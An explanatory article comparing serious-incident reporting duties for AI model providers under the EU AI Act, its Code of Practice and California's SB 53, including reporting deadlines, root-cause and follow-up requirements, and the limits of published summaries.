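Developers may have to report an incident to regulators well before they understand its cause. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

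The Code of Practice gives more specific deadlines. Providers can follow it to comply with the Act or show compliance in another way. The table compares its main deadlines, as described in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), with those in SB 53.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |
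| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

Neither set of rules requires a provider to reproduce a failure before reporting it. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. This is sensible, because a provider that waited to reproduce a rare failure might never report it. The Code does, however, require the tests that developers run on their models to be reproducible.

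Reruns matter more for the later reports. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories to the Code must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. They must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Some investigations may not find a single root cause, as with Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

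A separate EU reporting duty, in Article 73, will apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) describes early warning as one of the duty's aims. The EU has since postponed the rules for these systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

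SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An incident like the one at PocketOS would probably fall far below that level. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers will mostly have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries, which begin in 2027. Without figures on how much people use the models, these summaries won't show whether failure rates are rising.

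A 15-day deadline can also leave a mistaken explanation on record. If Anthropic's July incidents had been reportable under SB 53, the company would have had to file by about August 8, when it still considered them closer to an operational failure. The law, as published by CounselStack, allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to.
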